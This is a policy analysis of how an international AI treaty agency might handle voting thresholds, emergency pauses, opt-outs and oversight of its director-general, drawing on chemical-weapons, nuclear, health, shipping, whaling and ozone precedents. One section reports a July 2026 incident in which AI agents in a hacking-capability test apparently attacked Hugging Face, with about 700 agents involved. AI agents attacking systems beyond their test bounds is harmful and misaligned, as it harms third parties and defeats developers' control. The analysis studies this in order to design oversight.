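OPCW's director-general reported in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Members had instead asked for less formal missions, including in Syria, Ukraine and Britain. According to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026), France took part in a joint request for clarification in March 2026. This milder step gives the state concerned ten days to answer.

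A state that requests a challenge inspection has to accuse another government openly. It may expose its intelligence sources, and it will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. A reverse vote doesn't remove any of these deterrents. If an AI treaty let only states request emergency inspections, the procedure might go unused for the same reasons, so the director-general should also be able to start an inspection.

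Inspectors might also struggle to meet the deadlines. As of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors could enter the country, and 20 had not given adequate information on visas. Only 94 had flight clearances in place for special aircraft or a way to speed them up. An AI agency should settle these arrangements when a state joins, because a hostile government could otherwise use the lack of them to delay an inspection that the council had no power to stop.

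### Emergencies that officials declare

The International Energy Agency's founding treaty sets a measurable trigger for emergency measures. The secretariat makes a finding when members have lost, or can reasonably expect to lose, 7% of their normal oil supplies. A committee of members then meets within 48 hours to check the figures and has another 48 hours to report. The board must meet within the next 48 hours, and it has a final 48 hours to stop or change the emergency measures. If it does neither, members have 15 days to start reducing demand and sharing oil.

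In practice, governments have preferred to release emergency stocks by agreement. In 2005 they announced a release four days after Hurricane Katrina struck the United States, half the time the treaty allows just for confirming a shortage. Members with similar interests can evidently act faster than their rules require. The two AI powers may not agree so readily, so they have a greater need for a trigger set in advance, such as the discovery of an undeclared training run above the compute limit. A numerical threshold would be less useful for judging whether a model was behaving dangerously.

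The WHO's director-general has more discretion. Under the International Health Regulations, the director-general consults the affected state before declaring an emergency but does not need its consent. If the two still disagree after 48 hours, the director-general asks a committee of experts for advice and then decides. In 2022 the director-general declared mpox an emergency even though most of the committee opposed it.

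This procedure worked quickly in May 2026. A laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed an outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus on May 15, and the director-general declared an emergency the next day, according to WHO Africa. WHO published the formal statement, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), on May 17. The evidence was still thin, with eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases in one Congolese province and two confirmed cases in Uganda, according to TimesLIVE's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda health emergency of international concern* (2026). The expert committee did not meet until May 19, according to EMPHNET's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*.

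The director-general's recommendations in such an emergency expire after three months unless the director-general extends them. WHO published the first set on May 22 (*First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026) and the second on August 24 (*Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). A similar expiry date in an AI treaty would force the director-general to look at the evidence again.

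The quick declaration did not contain the epidemic. By November 17 there were more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, according to WHO (2026). This is weak evidence against acting early, because the virus was already spreading when the laboratory identified it and no approved vaccine existed. But the WHO could only recommend measures, and an AI agency's director-general with no more power than that would depend just as heavily on governments.

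Giving one official this power doesn't guarantee speed either. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the WHO's director-general waited until August to declare an emergency, more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak.

### Emergency powers in the AI drafts

The two draft agreements from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further than the health rules, because the director-general's emergency decisions would bind members. If delay posed a security risk, the director-general could immediately change the compute limits, the size of the chip clusters that the agency monitors and the boundaries of restricted research. Each change would last 30 days.

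The two drafts set different rules for keeping an emergency change to a limit. The draft that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, on the If Anyone Builds It website, lets the 15-member council keep the change by a majority of those voting. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires both the United States and China to agree. Under either draft, the old limit returns if the council doesn't act. Under a reverse vote, the new limit would stay until a majority voted to remove it.

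It is less clear whether anyone can cancel a change during the first 30 days. Scher and colleagues give both countries a general veto over the technical body. This veto may apply from the first day, since they expect in their commentary that the body's rapid decisions will survive it. If so, the director-general has no real emergency power over either country. Neither version of the article forbids the director-general to issue nearly the same change again on day 31, so drafters should also add that rule.

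Scher and colleagues also let the technical body pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the technical body considers the run safe. The general veto would presumably apply here too, so the United States could end a pause on an American developer, and China could end one on a Chinese developer.

The draft sets shorter deadlines for suspected violations than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. A state must acknowledge another's concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Once the council approves a challenge inspection, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council has no deadline for deciding, and either power can withhold consent.

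### The attack of July 2026, hour by hour

An incident in July 2026 allows a rough test of these procedures. From July 11 to 13, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published by OpenAI, the company found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them. The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking abilities.

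Hour 0 is the start of July 11. The attack ended by hour 72, the public learned of it after hour 120, and OpenAI traced it after hour 216. These figures come from dates alone, so they could be off by up to a day. The table shows how soon each procedure could have produced a result if it had begun at hour 216.

| Procedure | Result | Time needed | Hour | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director-general's order, as in the AI drafts | A restriction takes effect | None | 216 | July 20 |
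| Challenge inspection under the draft by Scher and colleagues, if both powers approve at once | Inspectors enter | 24 hours | 240 | July 21 |
| Declaration like the WHO's | An official warning, if the state agrees | Up to 48 hours | 264 | July 22 |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection, if inspectors arrive after 12 hours | Inspectors enter | Up to 120 hours | 336 | July 25 |
| Test-ban inspection | Inspectors reach the country | Up to 144 hours | 360 | July 26 |
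| Oil-sharing procedure | Members carry out the measures | Up to 23 days | 768 | August 12 |

Every procedure would have come too late to stop the attack. If the agency had known about the attack at hour 0, it could have acted before the attack ended under the first three procedures, but perhaps not under the others. The time it took to identify the source mattered more than the voting rule. After Hugging Face's disclosure, the director-general could have warned all developers or restricted their tests, but nobody could have requested an inspection without knowing which site to inspect. Requiring developers to monitor their agents and report incidents within hours would have saved more time than any change to the majority the council needs for a decision.

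A treaty should let the director-general pause a model's testing and use as well as its training. OpenAI's agents were running in a test, so an order to pause a training run might not have covered them, and a lower compute limit would not have switched them off. OpenAI moved to contain them on July 20, so an order that day would have been most useful for checking that the company had stopped them all and for halting similar tests elsewhere.

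A 30-day order issued on July 20 would have lapsed on August 19. A week later, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), which found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Council members would have had to vote on an extension without this evidence. They could avoid this by allowing one further 30-day extension by reverse vote if independent investigators asked for more time. Any longer restriction would need an ordinary vote in favor.

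### False alarms

Emergency pauses could be worth ordering even if most of them turn out to be unnecessary. With the figures used earlier, A loses 2 from a pause, and each of the 12 members would lose 100 in a disaster. The council as a whole gains from the pause if the chance of disaster is above about one in 600, but A gains only if the chance is above one in 50.

At a 1% risk, 99 of 100 such pauses would be false alarms. A would still lose 1 on balance from each pause, but the other 11 members would gain 1 each on average, so they could compensate A and still gain. A treaty could create a fund to pay this compensation, open only to developers that had reported the problem promptly. The fund should not pay developers more than they lose from the pause, or they would have a reason to provoke false alarms.

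The losses also add up. A would lose 20 from ten pauses, as much as from the permanent stop order in the earlier example. Drafters could limit the number of emergency pauses each state has to accept in a year without a vote. They could also match the measure to the evidence, because the power would be useless in a real emergency if the director-general had to prove the danger before doing anything. For instance, an unexplained incident might justify an immediate demand for records, and a confirmed escape by an AI system might justify a pause.

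### Abuse against a rival

B might request an inspection to learn A's secrets or report a false emergency to slow A's developers. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the accused state protect information unrelated to the suspicion. After the inspection, the convention's council reviews whether the request was abusive and, if so, whether the requester should pay some of the cost. That penalty is too small to deter abuse in AI, because the cost of an inspection is trivial compared with the value of a few weeks' lead over a rival. The test-ban treaty deters abuse better because its council can also suspend an abusive state's right to request inspections.

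Scher and colleagues limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. The cap reduces harassment, but a state planning to cheat might welcome it once its rival has used up the year's inspections on weak cases.

A treaty could also remove much of the reward for a false report by making pauses mutual. If the director-general paused a training run in A, comparable runs in B would stop too, so B could not use the time to catch up. But a developer far behind both powers could then halt all its main competitors by causing an incident of its own. The rule should therefore apply only when one AI power's report leads to a pause on the other.

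### When a state refuses to obey

A government can ignore an emergency order as easily as any other, and the agency has less time to persuade it. Each member could prepare by passing a law that requires developers to pause work for a short period as soon as the director-general orders it. The government could challenge the order during the pause, but the pause would take effect without waiting for a minister's decision.

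Inspectors already stationed at the largest data centers could confirm within hours whether a run had stopped. If the host expelled them or cut off their access, the director-general should have to tell all members that day, without a vote. The other AI power would then know it could no longer rely on the pause, and the host would have to consider this before refusing. A pause of 72 hours gives a government less reason to refuse than one of 30 days, so the first order should last only as long as inspectors need to find out what has happened.

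## Binding the states that lose a vote

Treaties rest on consent, so a majority can bind an outvoted state only if that state accepted the majority's power when it joined. For example, a government that never agreed to obey orders to pause a training run doesn't break the law by refusing one. Drafters therefore have to decide separately how many votes pass a proposal and which states must then comply.

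States can consent to each decision separately, as they do when they ratify the WHO's pandemic agreement, or once and in advance. Many treaties combine the two by binding every member that does not object in time. This default sped up amendments at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. Governments adopted amendments to a 1960 treaty on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, and each amendment needed formal acceptance, usually from two-thirds of the parties. None received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Later treaties count silence as acceptance, a procedure called tacit acceptance, and amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

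### Five ways to treat an outvoted state

The table runs from the procedure that binds outvoted states least to the one that binds them most.

| Decision | Who adopts it | How one state escapes | How objectors can stop it for everyone | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation standard | Two-thirds of ICAO's council | Files a "difference" | A majority of members disapprove | About 8 months after adoption |
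| Amendment on ship pollution | Two-thirds of parties voting | Objects, usually within 10 months | A third of parties, or parties with half of world tonnage, object | About 16 months after adoption |
| Health regulations | Majority of the WHO's plenary voting | Rejects or makes a reservation within 10 months | They cannot | 12 months after notice |
| Whaling limit | Three-quarters of members voting | Objects within 90 days, or longer if another state has objected | They cannot | 90 days after notice, or later if a state objects |
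| Ozone adjustment | Consensus or, failing that, special majorities | Leaves the treaty | They cannot | 6 months after notice |

Aviation has the loosest rule. States have three months to disapprove a new standard, according to an ICAO chart, and a majority has never done so, according to IMIBO's *ICAO Amendment Process*. Any state may still keep its own practice if it notifies ICAO of the difference. The deadline for this notice is one month before the standard applies according to the chart, but 60 days after adoption according to a European Union text published by Parlementaire Monitor. A state whose practice changes later can notify ICAO then.

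If a state uses this freedom to keep its safety rules below the standard, other countries need not recognize its certificates and licenses, as the training company Sassofia (2026) explains. But many governments neither comply nor report the difference. In 2013 ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* called the reporting of differences "far from satisfactory". Most states that failed to report had no effective procedure for identifying differences, and ICAO sometimes took years to publish the notices it received. An AI agency that copied this system would need inspectors to find unreported differences.

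In shipping, states can block an amendment collectively or opt out of it individually. The pollution treaty's rules on air emissions have 108 parties, according to IMO, so 36 of them, or one third, can stop an amendment by objecting. A few states with large registries can also stop one. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of world tonnage, mostly for foreign owners. A state that objects alone gains less, because other countries can still apply the rule to its ships in their ports.

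Under the International Health Regulations, a state can reject an amendment or accept it with a reservation. Other states can challenge a reservation as incompatible with the purpose of the regulations, but they cannot challenge a rejection. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments on July 18, 2025, a day before the deadline, saying they threatened its control over its own health policy. The amendments took effect for most other states that September. Other governments could still use the new rules, but the American rejection may have left them with less information from a major health system.

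Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol can speed up cuts in chemicals that the treaty already controls. They bind every party six months after the UN sends out formal notice, and no party can opt out. To add a new group of chemicals, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

### The dispute over a carbon price for ships

In April 2025 IMO members approved the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The United States did not attend. The framework would require large ocean-going ships to use cleaner fuel or pay for emissions above a set level. Formal adoption was planned for that October and needed a two-thirds majority of the parties voting.

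The United States could have objected after adoption, but that would have helped little, because few merchant ships fly the American flag and the foreign ships that carry most American trade would still have had to pay. Washington therefore tried to keep the framework from being adopted at all. In September the State Department confirmed it was preparing tariffs, visa restrictions and port levies, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Weighs Tariffs If Global Ship Emissions Charges Are Approved* (2025). A week before the vote, three cabinet secretaries threatened countries that supported the framework with higher port fees, a possible ban on their ships, and sanctions on officials, according to Shipping Telegraph's *US to take action against ships, seafarers, flags*.

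At the October session, the United States proposed that the framework should bind only states that opted in after the vote, according to gCaptain (2025). The law firm Sidley, in *The Trump Administration's Pushback Against a Global Shipping Carbon Levy*, noted that this would give Washington more time to lobby other countries. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipping industry association BIMCO, adds that under the US proposal some requirements might have come due before the framework was in force, because the text contained fixed dates that assumed tacit acceptance.

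Members never voted on that proposal, because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. The motion needed only a simple majority of those voting. In all, 127 states voted or abstained, but only 108 parties were entitled to vote on adopting the framework, so at least 19 states took part in the vote to delay a rule they could not have voted on.

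Supporters also worried that even if they won the vote, states with more than half of the world's shipping tonnage could overturn the result by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*.

The delay did not settle the dispute. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework entirely, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). At the next session, 59 countries supported it as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it. Five countries had switched back to supporting it and ten that had abstained now supported it, according to University College London researchers cited in Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. These shifts suggest that the threats had kept some supporters quiet, though backing the framework was also easier when countries were not making a binding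 decision.

A working group ended in November without agreeing on a text, and the committee then used the day reserved for the adoption vote to continue its ordinary meeting, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). On December 4, members postponed adoption until October 2027 (Arab News, *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*). They also approved a weaker text as the basis for talks. That text leaves the new emission targets open and would let companies invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into a fund, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The rules can now take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. The original framework is technically still under consideration (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul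 as Climate Talks Stall Again*, 2026).

Tacit acceptance applies only after adoption, so it did not fail here. But the fight over it shows that governments think the default is worth contesting when a rule is expensive. An AI treaty should fix the acceptance procedure for each type of decision in advance, so that opponents can't change it on the day of the vote. Postponing a binding measure for more than a few weeks should require the same majority as adopting it. A secret ballot would make it harder to punish individual states for their votes. But no procedure could stop an AI power from threatening to withhold chips from all members.

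### What whaling and ozone suggest

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Three countries that wanted to continue hunting took different routes:

- Norway objected in time. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and is still a member.
- Japan objected but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It went on hunting under an exception for scientific research, lost a case about this at the International Court of Justice in 2014, and left the commission in 2019.
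- Iceland did not object. It left in 1992, returned in 2002 with a reservation against the ban, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

Norway stayed with an opt-out from the whaling ban, Iceland rejoined only with one, and Japan left after giving up its own. The ban still achieved most of what its supporters wanted. Commercial whalers killed tens of thousands of whales a year in the early 1960s and have killed about 1,000 or fewer a year recently. Lower demand for whale products and American pressure also contributed to the decline, so the voting procedure explains only part of it.

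An earlier case turned out differently. In 1973 the commission set a limit of 5,000 minke whales in the Antarctic. Japan and the Soviet Union, which did nearly all the hunting there, objected and together took more than 7,000. The limit still bound the members that had no reason to exceed it. The two countries accepted later limits after the United States threatened their fish exports.

The ozone treaty has no such exit, and its parties have tightened it repeatedly. In 1990 they replaced a planned 50% cut in the main chemicals with a complete phase-out by 2000, and two years later they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996. Countries have since eliminated nearly all use of these chemicals. But the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, so the record doesn't show whether a great power would obey an adjustment it had voted against. Industry also developed substitutes,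 which made compliance much cheaper than it would be for an AI developer told to stop training larger models.

The treaty was also more flexible than its text suggests. Industrial countries were due to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005, but the parties let the United States keep using more than a third of its former amount on crops for which the pesticide had no good substitute. American farmers had to justify these uses again in later years, and the exemptions shrank. The exemptions needed the other parties' approval and covered named uses for limited periods, unlike Norway's objection to the whaling ban, which needs no approval and has no end date.

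These cases suggest that a regime can survive opt-outs if the objectors carry out little of the regulated activity and the other members gain from restraint even when the objectors do not take part. If the objectors carry out most of the activity, the rule restrains little of it.

### A lower compute limit with one state outside it

Suppose an AI agency prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. After a year, the example council votes to cut the limit to a third of that level to offset better algorithms. The treaty lets any member opt out of the change by objecting, and members that object remain bound by the old limit.

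| Who objects | Share of compute under the new limit | Members under the new limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 12 |
| One smaller member | 99% | 11 |
| B | 85% | 11 |
| A | 25% | 11 |
| A, then B in response | 10% | 10 |

If A objects, B must either fall further behind or object too. Suppose the two are equally able to exploit an advantage. Each power that observes the new limit loses 2 in progress. Each gains 5 in safety if both observe it, but just 1 if only one does. If one power objects alone, it also gains a lead worth 4, and its rival loses 4.

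| Choice | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| Both observe the new limit | 3 | 3 |
| Only A objects | 5 | −5 |
| Only B objects | −5 | 5 |
| Both object | 0 | 0 |

Each power does better by objecting, whatever the other does, so both object and neither gains anything. Both would be better off under a rule that let neither opt out. The AI powers therefore have a reason to accept a binding limit, which they would lack if only other states benefited. That reason disappears if they value the added safety at less than 2, or if one expects to win the race outright.

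Even if 99% of the world's compute were under the new limit, a single holdout state with the other 1% could train a dangerous model. That 1% might be about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Running together at 40% of their peak speed, these could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about three and a half hours. If the state left the agency and ignored even the old limit, it could train a model with about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a month, about 600 times the new limit. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At 40% of peak speed, 16 such chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

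Aviation can tolerate far more exceptions than AI can. An airline with poorly trained pilots mainly endangers its own passengers and the places it flies over, and other governments can refuse to let it land. They have no comparable way to keep out an AI system, because its owner can copy it and run it anywhere, and it can attack networks abroad without anyone crossing a border.

The shipping treaty's rule on collective objections would solve part of this problem. If objections from members with half the world's compute canceled a new limit for everyone, B would at least not have to observe the limit alone after A objected. But A would also regain a veto, even if it had lost the original vote by a wide margin. B, with only 15% of the world's compute, could not cancel a limit by itself.

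### Limiting the right to opt out

The most direct remedy is to allow no opt-out from a short list of rules, such as compute limits, access for inspectors and the duty to report incidents. States could still notify the agency that they depart from technical standards, if their own tests were at least as strict. Similarly, in aviation, states can depart from many standards in their own airspace, but ICAO's rules of the air apply without exception over the high seas.

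An AI power will accept such a list only if it controls what goes on it. The founding treaty could let the council lower the compute limit to no less than a tenth of the original figure and require ratification for anything lower, much as the Montreal Protocol separates adjustments from amendments. The council could also adopt each cut by a double majority that must include both AI powers, so neither would be bound by a limit it had voted against. Without that protection, A may prefer to stay outside the agency.

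Developers would also need to know when a lower limit would take effect. A six-month delay, as under the Montreal Protocol, is long enough to start and finish a large training run above the new limit. A 30-day delay for new runs would be safer, with a separate decision on runs already under way. If the danger was too great to wait, an emergency change to the limit could apply during those 30 days.

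A treaty could instead allow opt-outs but penalize them. A state that objected might lose imports of advanced chips, rented cloud capacity or the use of the agency's computing center. In the example above, a penalty worth more than 2 would keep either power from objecting if it expected the other to comply. If it expected the other to object, the penalty would have to exceed 5, because complying alone would leave it so much worse off. Like the penalties for violators, this would work better against small states than against the United States. Even a small state that objected despite the penalty would remain a danger, since it would keep the chips it already had.

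Time-limited objections would suit a state that needs time to adapt. The council could let an objector stay under the old limit for six months if it let inspectors remain and did not exceed that limit. The objection would then lapse unless the council voted to extend it for a named purpose, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did for methyl bromide. Even a short delay has a drawback, though. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, a training run at the old limit after six months would achieve what took about 1.7 times as much computing when the state objected.

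If members cannot opt out of a rule, some may leave the agency, as Japan left the whaling commission. The treaty should allow this, because a ban on withdrawal would deter states from joining and would not stop a determined government from leaving. The treaty can still require notice. The NPT requires three months, but a year would give other members more time to respond. Inspectors should keep full access during the notice period, and chips that a state received under the agreement should stay under monitoring after it leaves.

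The treaty should also require a state that suspends its withdrawal to serve the full notice period again if it later decides to leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that only one day remained.

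## What to leave to the secretariat

The members of an AI agency could not vote on every chip count, test method and set of training records, so the treaty has to leave some decisions to the secretariat. Voting weights and thresholds do not apply to those decisions, so states that want to influence them will compete over the choice of director-general, the secretariat's budget and the wording of its mandate in the treaty.

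The IAEA's choice of a new head in 2009 shows how closely governments watch such appointments. Japan's candidate, Yukiya Amano, fell one vote short of a two-thirds majority on the Board in March and won in July after one member abstained. In a leaked cable from that October, American diplomats reported that Amano had assured them he sided with the United States on key decisions, including those on Iran.

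### Delegating and pooling authority

Principal-agent theory describes what happens when one party (the principal) gives another (the agent) authority to act for it and can later take that authority back. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) applies the theory to international organizations, with member states as the principal and the organization as the agent. The agent may do less work than the principal wants, or shift policy toward its own preferences. States can limit this by choosing staff carefully, monitoring them and punishing them, but doing so takes time and money. Hawkins and colleagues expected states to delegate less when they want different things or when voting rules do not match the distribution of power. At least the first condition would apply to an AI agency, because the AI powers are rivals.

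Hawkins and colleagues also distinguish discretion, the freedom that states deliberately give staff, from autonomy, the independent action that remains possible after states have set up their controls. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for particular results.

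States can also give up control to each other by surrendering their individual vetoes and deciding together by vote, which *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) calls pooling. Hooghe and Marks scored 72 organizations on delegation and pooling in 2010 and found almost no correlation (r = 0.02). The International Maritime Organization is in the top tenth for pooling, but its staff mainly provide secretarial support. The Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, has a secretariat that drafts laws and can take members to court, but the members keep their vetoes over final decisions. A drafter can therefore combine strong staff with strict voting rules, or weak staff with majority votes.

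In the same data, organizations with more members delegated and pooled more. Those that covered more subjects delegated more but pooled less, and those with one dominant member delegated less. By these estimates, a worldwide agency concerned only with AI would be a good candidate for majority voting. The prediction for delegation to its staff is mixed, because a large membership is associated with more delegation and a narrow scope with less. That prediction is also weak, because the model explained only 24% of the variation in delegation, compared with about 65% in pooling. The delegation score covers nine powers, such as drafting the budget and proposing policies, but none specific to inspections.

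### Four kinds of work

| Work | Example for an AI agency | Who does it in existing bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Counting chips or adding up the compute a training run used | IAEA inspectors count nuclear material |
| Technical judgment | Deciding whether a model could help someone build a weapon | OPCW investigators identified who carried out chemical attacks |
| Discretionary judgment | Deciding whether a breach is serious or a danger justifies a pause | The IAEA's Board finds non-compliance; the WHO's director-general declares emergencies |
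| Sanction | Suspending a member's votes or cutting off its chip supplies | The OPCW's plenary suspended Syria's voting rights |

Staff usually take measurements and make technical judgments, while states keep control of sanctions. Agencies differ most in who makes discretionary judgments. The WHO director-general can declare an emergency alone, which governments may tolerate because the resulting recommendations do not bind them. At the IAEA, the Board of Governors makes findings of noncompliance, which can lead to Security Council sanctions.

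The IAEA's inspectors compare a state's records with what they find at its sites, and routine inspections need no Board vote. Each year the secretariat judges whether states have kept their declared nuclear material in peaceful use. For states that grant wider access, it also considers whether they have undeclared material. Any report of a breach still goes to the Board for a decision.

Two cases show how much room this leaves the Board. In November 2003 the director-general reported that Iran had hidden nuclear work for years, but the Board did not find non-compliance until September 2005. In November 2004 he reported that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The Board expressed concern but made no finding. South Korea had produced tiny amounts and cooperated with inspectors, but it was also an American ally. The outcome doesn't show which of these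 facts mattered most. In both cases every member could read the staff's account, whatever the Board decided.

The IAEA Statute places the director-general "under the authority of and subject to the control of the Board". It also forbids staff to take instructions from outside the agency, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Formally, a government can therefore direct the staff only by winning a vote on the Board.

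An AI agency could copy this division of labor, but its measurements would be harder to separate from policy. Suppose a developer uses one model to write training data for another. The second model's training run may be illegal if the compute spent on the data counts toward the 10^24 FLOP limit, but developers have an easy way around the limit if it doesn't. Members should vote in advance on what counts toward the limit and let staff apply those rules to particular companies.

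### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani of Brazil was the first director-general of the OPCW. Members renewed his appointment by acclamation in May 2000, a year before his first term ended. In early 2002 the United States, which paid 22% of the budget, set out to remove him. According to *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002), the United States accused him of mismanaging money and of threatening punitive inspections in five states that had complained about him. It also objected to his offer to provide inspectors for Iraq. Bustani blamed the financial trouble on chronic underfunding and thought the United States wanted someone more obedient.

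The United States first asked the Executive Council to call for his resignation. When that failed, it proposed his dismissal to a special session of the plenary. The International Labour Organization Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* (2003) records both votes.

| Organ | Yes | No | Abstained | Yes votes as a share of those voting yes or no | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
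| Council, March 2002 | 17 | 5 | 18 | 77% | Two-thirds of all 41 members | Failed |
| Plenary, April 2002 | 48 | 7 | 43 | 87% | Two-thirds of those voting | Passed |

Both results depended on whether abstentions counted. The Council's motion would have passed if they had not, and the plenary's would have failed if they had, because only 48 of the 98 states taking part voted yes. The plenary had first waited 24 hours in search of consensus (OPCW 2002). Brazil, China, Russia, Iran, Mexico, Cuba and Belarus voted against. An OPCW official told Brugger that Washington had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues, which may explain some of the support and abstentions.

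It is harder to judge whether Bustani deserved to go. Britain and other major contributors had complained to him in February 2001 about cuts to inspections, according to Hansard (2002), the record of the British Parliament, so the criticism of his management was not invented for the vote. But in the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*, Bustani recalled that his plans for Iraq "caused an uproar in Washington" and that by the end of December 2001 the Americans were clearly determined to remove him. Concern about management may have won allied votes for a removal that Washington also wanted for other reasons.

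The tribunal set the dismissal aside in 2003. It accepted that members had convened the session properly but called their stated reasons extremely vague. The judges reasoned that letting members dismiss a director-general at will would expose officials to political pressure. They accepted that grave misconduct might justify early removal, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body. Bustani received his pay for the rest of his term and €50,000 in damages. He did not ask for his job back, and members had already chosen Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina to replace him in July 2002 (Gordon 2002, *New OPCW Head Appointed*). A court ruling that comes a year after a dismissal is too late to protect an inspection that depended on the official.

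Neither the Chemical Weapons Convention nor the IAEA Statute has a rule on dismissing the director-general. *Article III* of the draft treaty by Yudkowsky and Soares lets the council do so by a two-thirds vote, but it lists no grounds and provides for no hearing. If that means two-thirds of those voting, seven council members could dismiss the director-general at a meeting of ten.

### Controls on a director-general

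| Control | What it is good for | How a state could abuse it | A possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment by supermajority | Excludes candidates whom many members distrust | Block every candidate | A lower threshold after 90 days |
| Fixed term | Gives members a regular chance to change leaders | Trade support for renewal against favors | One longer term with no renewal |
| Recall | Removes an official for serious misconduct | Punish an unwelcome finding | An independent hearing, then two-thirds of all members |
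| Budget | Limits the size of the staff and their work | Withhold money during an investigation | Budgets for several years and a reserve fund |
| Reversal by council vote | Corrects a particular mistake | Cancel a finding against itself | No vote for the accused state |
| Published reasons | Let members and outside experts check the work | Demand secrets or intelligence sources | A confidential annex for an independent reviewer |
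| Expert panel | Tests technical claims | Fill the panel with its own officials | Limits on current ties to government and industry |

Appointment rules are the most likely cause of deadlock. WTO members choose their director-general by consensus, and in October 2020 the United States alone opposed Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala. The post stayed empty for six months, until a new American administration supported her. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council acts by consensus, so either AI power could leave the agency without a permanent head. A treaty should name the deputy who takes over and give that deputy full powers, since a state might otherwise use a vacancy to prevent an inspection.

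A longer single term, perhaps of seven years, would remove the pressure to please governments before a renewal vote. But a poor director-general would also stay in office longer, so the agency would need a workable recall rule. Publishing reasons is the least burdensome of these controls. A director-general who has to explain why two similar training runs received different treatment will find it harder to favor one power, and a government that wants to reverse the decision will have to address the evidence.

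### Who can reverse a staff decision

Suppose the treaty lets staff cut the compute limit, and the example council can accept the cut or restore the old limit. A wants a cut of 10% and B wants 15%. The ten smaller members want 20%, 25% and so on up to 65%. Each member prefers whichever outcome is closer to its own figure, so A would accept a cut of 19% but reject one of 21%. The second column of the table assumes random voting, as in earlier calculations, and the third uses these preferences.

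| Rule | Patterns in which a staff decision takes effect | Largest cut the staff could make |
|---|---|---|
| A or B can cancel it | 1,024 (25%) | About 20% |
| Seven members must approve it | 1,586 (38.7%) | About 70% |
| It stands unless seven vote against | 2,510 (61.3%) | About 80% |
| It stands unless eight vote against | 3,302 (80.6%) | About 90% |

If either AI power can cancel a decision, A in effect sets the maximum cut, however expert the staff are. If a cut stands unless seven members object, a cautious director-general could impose one of nearly 80%, about twice what the members in the middle want. Both problems shrink if seven members can substitute their own figure, because the result would settle between 35% and 40%. The council should therefore be able to amend the staff's proposals for general limits. The director-general's 30-day emergency powers can cover urgent cases.

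Findings of fact need a different rule, since members should not bargain over how many chips inspectors counted. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested one for a scientific panel. The experts' text would be the default, a council of 40 states could change it only by a two-thirds majority, and any state could record its dissent in a footnote. But the council would also have to approve the whole report, by two-thirds if it could not reach consensus, so 14 states could block a report they lacked the votes to amend. An AI agency could avoid this by sending inspectors' reports to all members automatically. Its council could decline to act on a report or ask an expert panel to review it, but could not rewrite or withhold it.

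### Expertise, accountability and dependence

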